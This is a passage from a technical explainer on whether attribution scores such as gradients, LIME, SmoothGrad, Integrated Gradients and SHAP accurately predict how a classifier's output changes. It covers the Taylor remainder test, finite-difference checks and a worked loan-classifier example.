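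This pattern is worrying for attribution because a single output, such as a class probability, is most sensitive to changes along its gradient. However, the experiment measured embeddings, and the error for a probability also depends on the final layer.

Two of the researchers' other tests measured quantities closer to a classifier's output. One used ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000, takes the gradient of the log of the highest resulting class probability, and changes every colour value slightly according to the gradient's sign. At ODIN's step of 0.357 gray levels, the median change in this log probability was only 31% to 64% of the predicted change, depending on the classifier and the images. But the change had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of images.

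The other test used DeepFool, which searches for a small change that makes a classifier predict a different class. Its first step goes slightly past the point where the class should change according to the linear prediction. If that prediction were accurate, the step would always change the class. Across four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, although the median step was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels.

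Training shortened the radius in all three classification networks. Before training, the median radius was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 0.26 for ResNet-50. After training, all three medians were between 0.12 and 0.16. Szymkowiak and colleagues conclude that a linear prediction needs to be tested at the step a method actually uses, and that a method's success doesn't show that the prediction is accurate.

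### Adversarial training and the local linearity measure

Earlier measurements came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify them. Adversarial training searches for such inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The search usually follows the gradient of the training loss, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class.

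Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wanted to know how well this gradient predicts the loss ℓ. Their local linearity measure is the largest error anywhere within a given radius ε:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖h‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + h) − ℓ(x) − h·∇ℓ(x)|.

This measure is the largest |e(h)| in a ball around x, calculated with the loss instead of the class probability. ‖h‖ is the largest change to any colour value. Unlike the limit in the 2022 definition, the measure applies to a fixed step size, and a value of 0 means that the prediction is exact throughout the ball. The true maximum is hard to find for a deep network, so the researchers searched for it with 50 steps of gradient-based optimisation, and their values may be too low as a result.

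They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and measured γ at a radius of 8/255, or 8 gray levels per colour value. When the search for alterations during training took one or two steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1.

Because the loss is a logarithm, an error of 0.1 means misjudging the probability of the correct class by about 10%, while an error of 10 means misjudging it by a factor of about 22,000. In the networks trained with one or two steps, the loss had become so irregular that the search failed, and a stronger attack reduced their accuracy to 0%. The others kept an accuracy of about 46% under the same attack. All of these networks were adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary network would score.

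Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, observed a similar failure while training on CIFAR-10. With one-step searches, the error of the linear prediction suddenly jumped, and the network lost its resistance to stronger attacks at the same time. With a multi-step method, the error stayed negligible throughout. To reduce the error, both papers add a penalty on it to the training objective, so developers can to some extent train a network to have more predictable gradients.

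These results seem to conflict with the newer measurements. Szymkowiak and colleagues found a median radius of 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, only slightly larger than the 0.15 for the ordinary version. The results probably differ because the local linearity measure uses the absolute error, while the radius depends on the error relative to the predicted change. Adversarial training makes the predicted change much smaller, so the absolute error can shrink even if the relative error doesn't.

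Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added up the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries on ImageNet. The average total was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B network and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For ResNet-50, the totals were 3,013 and 57. If each colour value can change by at most a given amount, the largest change in loss that the gradient predicts is that amount times the total. Adversarial training therefore reduced the largest predicted change about a hundredfold for Swin-B.

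An adversarially trained network therefore better protects against large unexpected changes in its output, but its scores are not necessarily more accurate in percentage terms. The experiments used different outputs, datasets and step sizes, so this explanation is plausible but not a direct finding.

### What one exact gradient reveals

So far, we have assumed that the reader knows β or can measure the error, but a loan applicant usually sees only the output and the scores. Günther and colleagues ask whether the applicant can then learn anything from the scores about the model's other outputs.

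Günther and colleagues start with a set F of functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows. The output at x₀ rules out the functions in F that give a different output there, and the explanation then rules out those that would receive a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible outputs on other data. More exactly, they draw a random sample of n inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining functions could give on it. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if, with probability above zero, the list is shorter after the explanation than before it.

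Under the framework, an explanation is informative only if it rules out some combination of outputs on a random sample, not just some functions. For a decision tree, a gradient of 0 at x₀ rules out every tree with a threshold exactly at x₀. But shifting that threshold slightly can give a tree with the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient rules out no combination of outputs and is uninformative.

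Their Theorem 5.2 applies this test to exact gradients, for data spread over a closed and bounded set of inputs with positive density. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is completely uninformative. It is informative if the reader knows a limit on the gradient's length and a limit β on how fast the gradient changes.

The first half has a simple proof. Let f be the bank's model, and let g be any other differentiable function with the same output at x₀. If we draw a sample of other applicants, then with probability 1 none of them is exactly at x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can then build a third function that equals f in the middle of the ball and g outside it, with a smooth transition in between. This function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs for everyone in the sample. Since g could be any differentiable function with the right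 output at x₀, knowing f's gradient there doesn't rule out any of the outputs such a function could give for the sample.

Limiting only the gradient's length doesn't help. A small ripple can change the gradient at one point while barely changing the output. For example, adding sin(10,000t)/10,000 to a function of one feature, where t is the distance from x₀, raises the slope at x₀ by 1 but never changes the output by more than 0.0001. Günther and colleagues confine a ripple of this kind to a small ball and show that the gradient's length can stay within the limit everywhere.

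A limit on β excludes such ripples because they curve too sharply. The second derivative of this one reaches 10,000. If β is 0.48, as for the first bank, a sine-shaped ripple with a slope of 0.1 must be at least 0.02 high, so it also visibly changes the output nearby.

The proof of the theorem's second half uses the quadratic error bound. Suppose the gradient at x₀ is not zero, and take a narrow cone of inputs that starts at x₀ and points along the gradient. Close enough to x₀, every function with this gradient and the given β has a higher output in the cone than at x₀. The mirror image 2f(x₀) − f(x) has the same output at x₀ and satisfies the same two limits, but its output in this part of the cone is lower than at x₀. A random sample has some chance of landing entirely in this part of the cone, and knowing the gradient then rules out the mirror image's outputs on that sample. A similar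 argument covers a gradient of zero.

Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) at the first bank knows that the output is 0.731, that the gradient is never longer than 0.56, and that β is 0.48. Without knowing the gradient at that point, the applicant can predict only that a 0.1 rise in income would put the output between 0.675 and 0.787. Knowing the gradient narrows the range to between 0.768 and 0.773, and the actual output is 0.7685. At the second bank, where β is 48, the output after the same rise could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1 even when the gradient is known. For a rise of 1, the second bank's error bound is 24, so knowing the gradient doesn't narrow the range at all.

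Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative result holds for any finite number of explanations. If the model may be any differentiable function, even its exact gradients at a thousand applicants rule out no outputs for a random sample of other applicants. Each gradient constrains the function only within an arbitrarily small ball around that applicant, and a flexible enough function can take any values outside those balls. The result seems surprising because people often combine many local explanations to understand a whole model.

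The proof relies on functions with a special patch around each explained applicant, and ordinary training is unlikely to give a bank such a function. A reader who considers these functions very improbable could still learn a lot from a gradient. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and they leave arguments from probability to future work. The theorem is therefore best understood as showing that the reader needs some assumption about the model, not that gradients are useless in practice. The image measurements show that this assumption can't just be that trained networks are smooth enough for the gradient to predict the effect of any small step.

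"Informative" is also a weak standard. It requires only some chance of excluding some outputs, and both the chance and the set of excluded outputs may be negligible. The paper calls it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and restricts its results to tabular data.

One remedy is to report the gradient with a radius and a limit, β, on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes the gradient informative, even when the reader otherwise knows only that the model's gradient is continuous and of limited length. The first bank could give the applicant the scores (0.393, −0.197) and a β of 0.48 that holds everywhere, which is enough to calculate the largest possible error for any change. For a two-class ReLU network, the radius could be the distance to the nearest region edge. Within that radius, β is at most 0.0962 times the squared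 length of the gradient of the logit difference, so the radius and this limit on β can both be calculated from derivatives at the applicant's input.

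## How can one test an attribution method against the definition?

Anyone who can run a classifier can compute the error e(h) for a series of shrinking perturbations and see how fast it falls. Scientific programmers have long used this procedure, the Taylor remainder test, to check code that computes the gradients of simulations. The test works equally well on attribution scores because the remainder, the change in output minus the linear prediction, is e(h).

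### Halving the step

The procedure is:

1. Choose an input x and a class, and compute the scores s(x) once.
2. Choose a direction u of length 1 and a starting step t.
3. Compute the error, C(x + tu) − C(x) − t(u·s(x)).
4. Halve t and compute the error again, several times over.
5. Divide each error by the next one.

If the output is twice differentiable, the error is approximately t(u·(g − s)) + ct², where g is the gradient and c is half the output's curvature in the direction u. When the scores are correct, only ct² remains, and halving t divides it by four. Wrong scores usually leave the first term as well, which only halves and therefore dominates once t is small.

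Suppose a method gives the applicant at (1, 1) at the first bank an income score equal to the exact partial derivative, about 0.393, and a debt score of −0.1. The income score is correct, but the debt score should be −0.197.

| Step | Error, income rises | Times smaller | Error, debt rises | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.00186 | | −0.0101 | |
| 0.05 | −0.00046 | 4.04 | −0.0049 | 2.04 |
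| 0.025 | −0.00011 | 4.02 | −0.0024 | 2.02 |
| 0.0125 | −0.00003 | 4.01 | −0.0012 | 2.01 |

The income score passes and the debt score fails. When debt rises, the error divided by the step tends to −0.0966 as the step shrinks. This limit is the true rate minus the debt score of −0.1, so the true rate is −0.1 − 0.0966 = −0.1966.

Programmers usually report the order of convergence, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive errors. It is 2 when the error falls fourfold and 1 when it falls twofold. Farrell, Ham and colleagues (2012), in *Automated derivation of the adjoint of high-level transient finite element programs*, tested the gradient of a fluid simulation with more than a million unknowns. They halved the step in a random direction four times, and the order stayed between 1.998 and 2.002. *Verification*, part of the documentation for the same software, dolfin-adjoint,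 shows a deliberate failure in which the proposed gradient is zero and the errors only halve.

Gradients also fail this test in practice. *Differentiable Lagrangian Shock Hydrodynamics with Application to Stable Shock Acceleration* (2025) compares two ways of differentiating the same small simulation. One gradient passed the test, but the error of the other, which came from a traditional method, did not fall at the required rate.

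The definition does not require the error to fall fourfold each time the step is halved. For the earlier classifier C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−|x|^1.5)), the correct score's error at x = 0 shrinks only by a factor of 2.83 per halving. The definition also allows an error of |h|/ln(1/|h|), which shrinks only by a factor of 2.10 when a step of one millionth is halved and is hard to distinguish in practice from a failure.

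The test needs several halvings of the step because a single one can mislead. If the income score were 0.375 instead of 0.393, the error would be −0.0039 at a step of 0.2 and −0.00003 at 0.1. The result at 0.1 looks excellent only because the error from the wrong score nearly cancels the error from curvature there. At 0.05 the error would grow to 0.00045, and with further halvings it would eventually fall by about half each time.

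### Which directions to test

Someone who varied only income would have accepted both scores in the table. tlm_adjoint is another package that differentiates simulations, and its guide *Verifying derivative calculations* notes that each run of the test verifies only one direction and suggests repeating it with new directions.

For a differentiable classifier, testing each feature separately identifies every wrong score. But an image with 150,528 input values needs that many tests.

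A random direction changes all the features at once. In the loan example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives errors of −0.0078 at a step of 0.1 and −0.0039 at 0.05, so one run detects the wrong debt score. The test misses wrong scores only if the direction is orthogonal to g − s, which has zero probability for a direction drawn from a continuous distribution.

Detection can still be difficult when only a few scores are wrong. A typical random direction has about 1/388 of its length along any one feature of the image, so a score that is wrong by 0.1 adds only about 0.00026 to the error per unit of step. Curvature can hide this error until the step is very small. *Tidal turbine array optimisation using the adjoint approach* (2013) reports using many random directions, which reduces the effect of an unlucky choice but does not remove this weakness.

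The machine-learning library PyTorch offers both approaches in its gradient checker. According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the default mode changes every input value in turn, while a much faster mode uses one random direction. If the fast mode finds a discrepancy, the user can run the default mode to locate it.

Some random directions are worth testing even after every feature has passed, because the classifier may not be differentiable at the input. For the earlier function 0.5 + xy/√(x² + y²), the scores (0, 0) at the origin pass when each feature changes alone but fail when both increase together.

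The direction should also account for the features' scales. If income is in dollars and another feature is a ratio between 0 and 1, a random step of length 1 barely changes income but may take the ratio out of its range. One can rescale the features first or test them in groups. *ADEPTS* (2026), which describes a program that simulates flow in the Earth's mantle, tests the initial temperatures separately from the physical parameters.

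### What can spoil the test

If the first steps are too large, a correct score can look wrong. At the second bank, whose classifier is ten times as steep, halving the step from 1 to 0.5 makes the exact income score's error only 2.16 times smaller. The output is so close to 1 at both steps that nearly all the error comes from the prediction, which is proportional to the step. The ratio rises at smaller steps, from 3.05 between 0.2 and 0.1 to 3.98 between 0.05 and 0.025. Halving the step until the ratio settles avoids this problem.

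When the step is very small, subtracting the two nearly equal outputs leaves mostly rounding error, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In 64-bit arithmetic (double precision), rounding can shift an output near 0.73 by about 10^−16. The income score's error, about −0.18t², shrinks to that size when t is about 2 × 10^−8. In 32-bit arithmetic (single precision), it shrinks to the size of the rounding error when t is about 0.0006.

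Below that point the errors stop shrinking and fluctuate, with ratios near 1. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) reports a test in which a correct gradient's error fell at second order while the step shrank by a factor of 100 million, then levelled off. The paper recommends judging the rate only over steps where the error still falls. Switching to double precision also helps, but not if the bank's software reports the probability to only four decimal places. The difference between two outputs can then be wrong by 0.0001, which is about the size of the income score's error at a step of 0.025.

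Kinks can produce several patterns, including a sudden drop in the error as the step shrinks. For the function max(0, x) at x = −0.03, the correct score is 0. Steps of 0.1 and 0.05 cross the kink at 0 and give errors of 0.07 and 0.02, but a step of 0.025 gives no error. The drop suggests that the larger steps crossed a kink, so the smaller steps are more trustworthy. A jump has a similar effect. For the applicant who earns 39 thousand dollars under the earlier decision tree, the error stays at 0.5 until the step is too small to reach the threshold of 40 thousand, and then becomes 0.

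If the kink is exactly at the input, no score can pass in every direction. To distinguish this from a wrong score, we can add the errors for steps in opposite directions:

e(tu) + e(−tu) = C(x + tu) + C(x − tu) − 2C(x).

The scores cancel in the sum, so it depends only on the classifier. Halving the step divides the sum by about four if the output is twice differentiable with nonzero curvature in that direction, but only by about two at a kink. For the loan applicant's debt, the sum is −0.00091 at a step of 0.1 and −0.00023 at 0.05, a roughly fourfold drop, so the failure is due to the score rather than a kink. For max(0, x) at x = 0, the sum equals the step, so halving the step only halves the sum.

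In a deep ReLU network, few step sizes may be both small enough to avoid the kinks and large enough to keep rounding error negligible. If the nearest kink were 0.002 to 0.008 away, as Hanin and Rolnick's results imply for a small network, and the output curved as much as the loan classifier's, the step could be halved only a few times in single precision before rounding error interfered. The test would then need double precision.

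In directions with no curvature, the error of a correct score falls faster than expected. For the applicant at (0, 0), the logistic function has zero curvature, and the income score's error becomes about eight times smaller each time the change in income is halved. Documentation for the optimisation package cashocs counts any order of about 2 or more as a pass. If debt rises twice as fast as income, the loan classifier's output doesn't change, so correct scores have only rounding error and the ratios are meaningless. One should then check that the errors are as small as rounding would make them, and try another direction.

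### Random noise in the scores

Some attribution methods return different scores each time they run. Potyka and colleagues point out that LIME's scores are noisy because they depend on which neighbours of the input it randomly samples. If we recompute such scores at every step, the ratios between successive errors become erratic. If we compute them only once, the noise acts like any other mistake in the scores, and the error eventually falls only twofold at each step.

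For example, suppose a method gives the right income score on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.01. The noise typically contributes 0.01t to the error and the curvature contributes 0.18t², so the noise contributes more for steps below about 0.055. The method may therefore appear to pass at larger steps and fail at smaller ones.

Repeating the test with different random seeds can separate noise from bias. Averaging the scores from 100 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.001, so the twofold fall begins only below a step of about 0.0055. If more averaging keeps lowering this point, the average score may well be correct. If the error divided by the step instead settles at a nonzero value, the method is biased. Even a correct average doesn't make the individual explanations faithful, and an applicant usually receives only one.

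Rounding the scores has a similar effect. Rounding the income score to 0.393 changes it by about 0.0002, which is enough to dominate the error at steps well below 0.001. The test therefore needs the scores at full precision. A failure this small has little practical importance, so anyone who reports a failure should also give the size of the mistake.

### Estimating the gradient from outputs

Another approach is to estimate the gradient and compare the scores with it. The simplest estimate raises one feature by t and divides the change in output by t. A central finite difference uses steps in both directions:

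(C(x + tu) − C(x − tu)) / 2t,

where u changes only the chosen feature. Curvature affects both outputs equally and cancels, so the estimate is usually much more accurate. With a step of 0.1, the one-sided estimate of the loan applicant's income score is 0.3747 and the central estimate is 0.3928, while the true value is 0.3932. Estimating all the scores takes two evaluations per feature but doesn't require access to the classifier's code.

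Farrell and colleagues use the same cancellation in a symmetric version of the Taylor test. If the gradient is correct, the error becomes eight times smaller each time the step is halved. They chose this version for a strongly nonlinear simulation because the expected rate appears at larger steps.

The main difficulty with finite differences is choosing the step t. For a central difference, the approximation error grows as t², while the rounding error grows as 1/t. The total error therefore has a V shape when plotted against the step on logarithmic scales. Mikulski and Uhl (2026) found this shape in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* when they compared central differences with automatic differentiation on randomly initialised networks. The best step was roughly proportional to the cube root of the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the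 computer can store.

That cube root is about 0.000006 in double precision and 0.005 in single precision. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, Mikulski and Uhl found that the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of the inputs. They concluded that finite differences are unsuitable in that format.

PyTorch's gradient checker has used a default step of 0.000001. Caffe2's *Python API*, which reproduces the checker's code, warns that the default values are for double precision and that the check will probably fail at lower precision. With this step in single precision, rounding the two outputs could shift the estimated income score by about 0.03, or 8%. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?* recommends a step of 0.001 or 0.0001 instead.

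If the outputs are noisy, the step must be larger. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses a step equal to the cube root of 3ν/M for central differences, where ν is the standard deviation of the noise and M is a bound on the third derivative. For income at the first bank, M is 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a step of about 0.14. When the software rounds probabilities to four decimals, a similar calculation gives a best step of about 0.08 and an income score accurate to within 0.001.

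Outsiders rarely know M, but they can try a series of decreasing steps and watch how the estimate changes. Stepleman and Winarsky's rule, described in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021), is to keep reducing the step as long as the differences between consecutive estimates keep shrinking.

A finite difference with a fixed step is not itself a locally quantitatively faithful method. The one-sided estimate with a step of 0.1 gives the score of 0.375, which seemed accurate at that step but failed with further halving. The central estimate is closer but would also fail after enough halving.

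Gradient scores computed by software also need checking. Mikulski and Uhl describe an error that occurs when a program computes derivatives for many inputs at once by differentiating the sum of their outputs. If the inputs in a batch affect one another's outputs, as they can with batch normalisation, the result for one input also includes its effect on the other outputs. The software gives no warning, but one can detect the error by changing one input and looking only at its own output.

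### What a pass establishes

Passing the test shows only that the error fell at the expected rate for the tested inputs, classes, directions and steps. dolfin-adjoint's documentation says that halving the step can "rigorously" verify a gradient, which is too strong, because no finite number of evaluations can verify a limit. For example, one could add a small ripple, confined to changes smaller than 0.0125, to the loan classifier that alters the gradient at (1, 1) without altering any number in the table.

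A limit β on how fast the gradient changes rules out such ripples and turns the test into a guarantee. Because the gradient's own error is then at most βt²/2, the scores must satisfy

|u·(g − s)| ≤ |e(tu)|/t + βt/2.

For the first bank, β is 0.48. At a step of 0.0125, the income score's error is −0.0000285, so the score must be within 0.0053 of the true rate, and smaller steps tighten this bound. By the same reasoning, the debt score must be wrong by at least 0.094. The halvings are needed only when β is unknown, because otherwise one step is enough for either conclusion.

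The definition also covers every input and class. If a method passes at all 100 inputs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it would fail the same test at no more than about 3% of inputs from that distribution. It could still fail for many unusual applicants, who may be the ones most in need of an explanation. Showing that a method is unfaithful takes much less work, because a confirmed failure at one input is enough.

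## Do LIME, SHAP and other popular methods satisfy the definition?

By the uniqueness theorem, an attribution method satisfies the definition for a differentiable classifier only if its scores equal the gradient at every input. LIME, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP do not meet this condition, though some come much closer than others. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over other inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients measure how much each feature contributes to a total difference in output, rather than the rate at which the output changes with that feature.

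The table gives scores for the first bank's loan applicant at (1, 1). The bank's classifier is C(x) = σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ is the logistic function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the applicant with a reference input, so their scores depend on the choice of reference.

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.393 | −0.197 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.347 | −0.174 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 0.462 | −0.231 |
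| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | 0.421 | −0.190 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, reference (2, 1) | −0.222 | 0 |

With the reference (0, 0), both methods give scores close to the gradient, but only because the applicant is one unit from the reference in each feature. If the reference is instead (2, 1), someone who earns more than the applicant and owes the same, income gets a negative score and debt gets a score of zero.

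### LIME's default scores describe ranges of values

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what LIME does by default with tabular data:

1. Divide the values of each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. Create a sample by choosing a bin at random for every feature and drawing a value from that bin. Repeat many times.
3. Run the classifier on the samples.
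4. For each sample and feature, record a 1 if the value is in the same bin as the input x, and a 0 if not.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from these ones and zeros, giving more weight to samples that share more bins with x.

The scores are the coefficients of the linear model, so an income score describes the effect of having an income in the applicant's bin rather than in one of the other three.

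Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, default LIME's scores depend only on which bins contain the input. Two applicants in the same bins get the same scores, even if the classifier is much steeper at one than at the other. The loan classifier's gradient changes continuously, so LIME's scores can't match it throughout a bin.

The scores can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a model's output is linear and rises by 1 for each standard deviation of income, and incomes are normally distributed. With many samples and no penalty on large coefficients, the income score is the average income inside the applicant's bin minus the average outside it, measured in standard deviations. The score is therefore negative for an applicant in the lowest income bin, even though raising their income would raise the output.

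| Applicant's income bin | Average inside | Average outside | LIME score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −1.27 | 0.42 | −1.69 | 1 |
| Second quarter | −0.32 | 0.11 | −0.43 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Highest quarter | 1.27 | −0.42 | 1.69 | 1 |

For applicants with incomes in the lower half, LIME gives income a negative score, although earning more would raise the output. The score correctly reflects that a low income counts against them, but anyone who read it as the effect of a small rise in income would get the direction wrong.

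Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had earlier derived the scores for a linear model under a slightly different weighting of the samples. If the model's rate for feature j is aⱼ, the score approaches

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the same bin as the input, and θⱼ depends on the bin's edges and on the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The factor that multiplies aⱼ is again the difference between the weighted averages inside and outside the bin.

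Each of these LIME scores is proportional to the matching component of the gradient, but the factor differs between features. The scores together are therefore not proportional to the gradient, although they have been described that way. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and LIME's scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. Read as rates, those scores predict that raising both features by 1 will raise the output by 7.3, but the output doesn't change.

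When the researchers lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's score fell to zero, although the model depends on both features equally. Their formula gives that score the wrong sign at even lower bandwidths.

The formula guarantees that a feature the linear model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. In the same experiment, the model ignored eight other features, and LIME's scores for them were close to zero.

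Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the fitted model generally gives the wrong output at the input itself, and that taking more samples doesn't remove this error. The error doesn't by itself violate the definition, because the definition starts from the classifier's true output C(x) and uses only the scores to predict the change. A fitted model could be too high by 0.1 everywhere and still have the right slopes. Potyka and colleagues cite the result as evidence against LIME, but LIME fails the definition because its coefficients are wrong.

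### Why a smaller neighbourhood can make LIME worse

Reducing LIME's bandwidth can make every score zero, even though it gives nearby samples more weight and so might be expected to bring the scores closer to the gradient. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this at a bandwidth of 0.1 when they turned off the bins and explained a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. Raising the bandwidth from the usual 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

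LIME chooses its samples without regard to the bandwidth, which affects only their weights. In the formula that Gaudel and colleagues give, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of exp(−1/σ²), where σ here is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.1 this is about 4 × 10^−44. Nearly all the weight then falls on the input itself, and one point isn't enough to estimate a slope. LIME's documentation lists ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, as the default fitting method. With almost no weight on the other samples, the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients to zero.

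For a random forest, zero is the correct local score at almost every input. But LIME's zeros come from how it weights its samples, so it would return zeros for a smooth classifier too.

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws the samples closer to the input as the bandwidth shrinks and weights them all equally. If the classifier is differentiable and the linear model may use every feature, the fitted coefficients approach the gradient as the bandwidth goes to zero. At any fixed bandwidth they usually differ from it, so s-LIME satisfies the definition only in the limit. The method also needs inputs that can vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to text, as Gaudel and colleagues note.

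### Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the gradients computed at those copies. The motivation, according to Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, is that if the gradient fluctuates sharply over small distances, its value at one point may be less meaningful than a local average.

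SmoothGrad's expected scores are the exact gradient of a different classifier. Let C̃(x) be the average of C(x + δ) over random noise δ. This is a blurred version of C. For a smooth classifier such as the bank's, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so

∇C̃(x) = average of g(x + δ).

SmoothGrad with unlimited samples is therefore locally quantitatively faithful to C̃, but generally not to C. For the loan applicant, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature gives an income score of 0.347, about 12% below the gradient's 0.393, because many of the noisy copies lie where the logistic function is flatter. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.391. The difference shrinks roughly with the square of the standard deviation, but it disappears only for special classifiers, such as linear ones.

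Agarwal and colleagues compare SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME has no bins, draws its samples from a normal distribution around the input and weights them equally. For tabular data, it is the same as s-LIME without a limit on the number of features. Their Theorem 1 proves that, with the same noise, the expected scores of SmoothGrad and C-LIME are identical:

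average of g(a) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, C(a)).

Here a is a random input near x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, C(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. The right-hand side is the standard formula for the slopes of a least-squares fit. It equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution. One can therefore compute SmoothGrad's expected scores from the classifier's outputs, without derivatives.

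C-LIME fits its scores by least squares, so they give the linear prediction with the smallest mean squared error over perturbations of the chosen size. Someone who cares about changes of about 0.5 may prefer these scores to the gradient, which is the best choice only for much smaller changes.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME also have random errors because they use finitely many samples. Agarwal and colleagues give upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for C-LIME grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and also rises as the noise shrinks. In their experiments, however, both methods converged faster with less noise. One likely reason is that the classifier is closer to linear over a smaller neighbourhood, so the fit has less error to average out.

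Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the expected scores change gradually with the input. If the gradient is never longer than G and the noise has standard deviation s, the scores at two inputs differ by at most G/(2s) times the distance between them, so more noise makes the scores more stable. Potyka and colleagues question whether stability is always desirable, because if a classifier changes abruptly, a faithful explanation should too. They are right when the goal is to predict small changes, because an average over nearby inputs can hide irregularities that a user needs to know about.

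### Without bins, LIME averages around another point

LIME still differs from C-LIME when its bins are turned off. According to the documentation, LIME then draws its samples around the average of the training data unless the user chooses to centre them on the input. In its source code, LIME measures distances in standard deviations and sets the kernel width, its name for the bandwidth, to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

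With these settings, multiplying a normal distribution around the training average by LIME's weights gives another normal distribution. For k features, its centre lies 1/(1 + 0.5625k) of the way from the training average to the input x. By the argument behind Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, LIME's expected coefficients are the average gradient over this new distribution, if we ignore the ridge penalty.

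| Number of features | Position of the centre, from the average (0) to the input (1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.06 |

With 30 features, LIME's explanation of any one input mostly describes the classifier's behaviour around the average input, so it is only weakly local. The spread of the samples also barely narrows, to a standard deviation 0.97 times the original.

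LIME also divides each feature by its standard deviation before fitting the linear model, so its scores are rates per standard deviation. Predicting the effect of a perturbation in the original units requires dividing the score by the feature's standard deviation. Without this conversion, the scores would fail the definition even if LIME fit a linear classifier perfectly.

### Integrated Gradients

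With a reference input x′, the Integrated Gradients score for feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average partial derivative along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front converts this average rate into a change in output. For the loan applicant and the reference (0, 0), points on the line have the form (t, t), and the classifier's output at each is σ(t). The slope for income is 2σ′(t), where σ′ is the derivative of the logistic function, and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is 2(σ(1) − σ(0)), or 0.462. For debt the average is −0.231. Both features change by 1, so these averages are also the scores, and they add up to 0.231, as completeness requires.

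The income score of 0.462 is higher than the gradient of 0.393 because the classifier is steeper near the reference. If the score is used as the rate of change in the output, the prediction error per unit of income approaches −0.069 instead of 0 as the change in income shrinks.

With the reference (2, 1), the applicant's debt equals the reference debt, so xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero and debt gets a score of zero. This correctly implies that debt explains none of the difference between the two applicants, but changing the debt could still affect the output.

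Dividing each score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ gives the average slope, which tends to the gradient as the reference approaches the input. Without that division, the scores tend to zero. If the function is linear in the input, the average slope equals the gradient for any reference with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ.

### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It starts with a reference input and replaces the features one at a time with their values from x. A feature's score is the average change in output from replacing it, over all possible orders.

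SHAP replaces the values in the reference (0, 0) with the loan applicant's values one at a time, in both possible orders. Replacing income first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.881, an increase of 0.381. Replacing it after the debt raises the output from 0.269 to 0.731, an increase of 0.462. The income score is the average of these increases, 0.421. The debt lowers the output by 0.231 if it is replaced first and by 0.150 if it is replaced second, so its score is −0.190. Each step replaces a whole value, so a SHAP score generally depends on the classifier's outputs far from x.

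In practice SHAP usually averages over many reference inputs. Sarpong and Commey write the output for a set S of features that come from x as the average of C(x_S, x′), where the features outside S come from a random reference x′. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, this average is

v(S) = b + Σ_{i in S} wᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i not in S} wᵢmᵢ,

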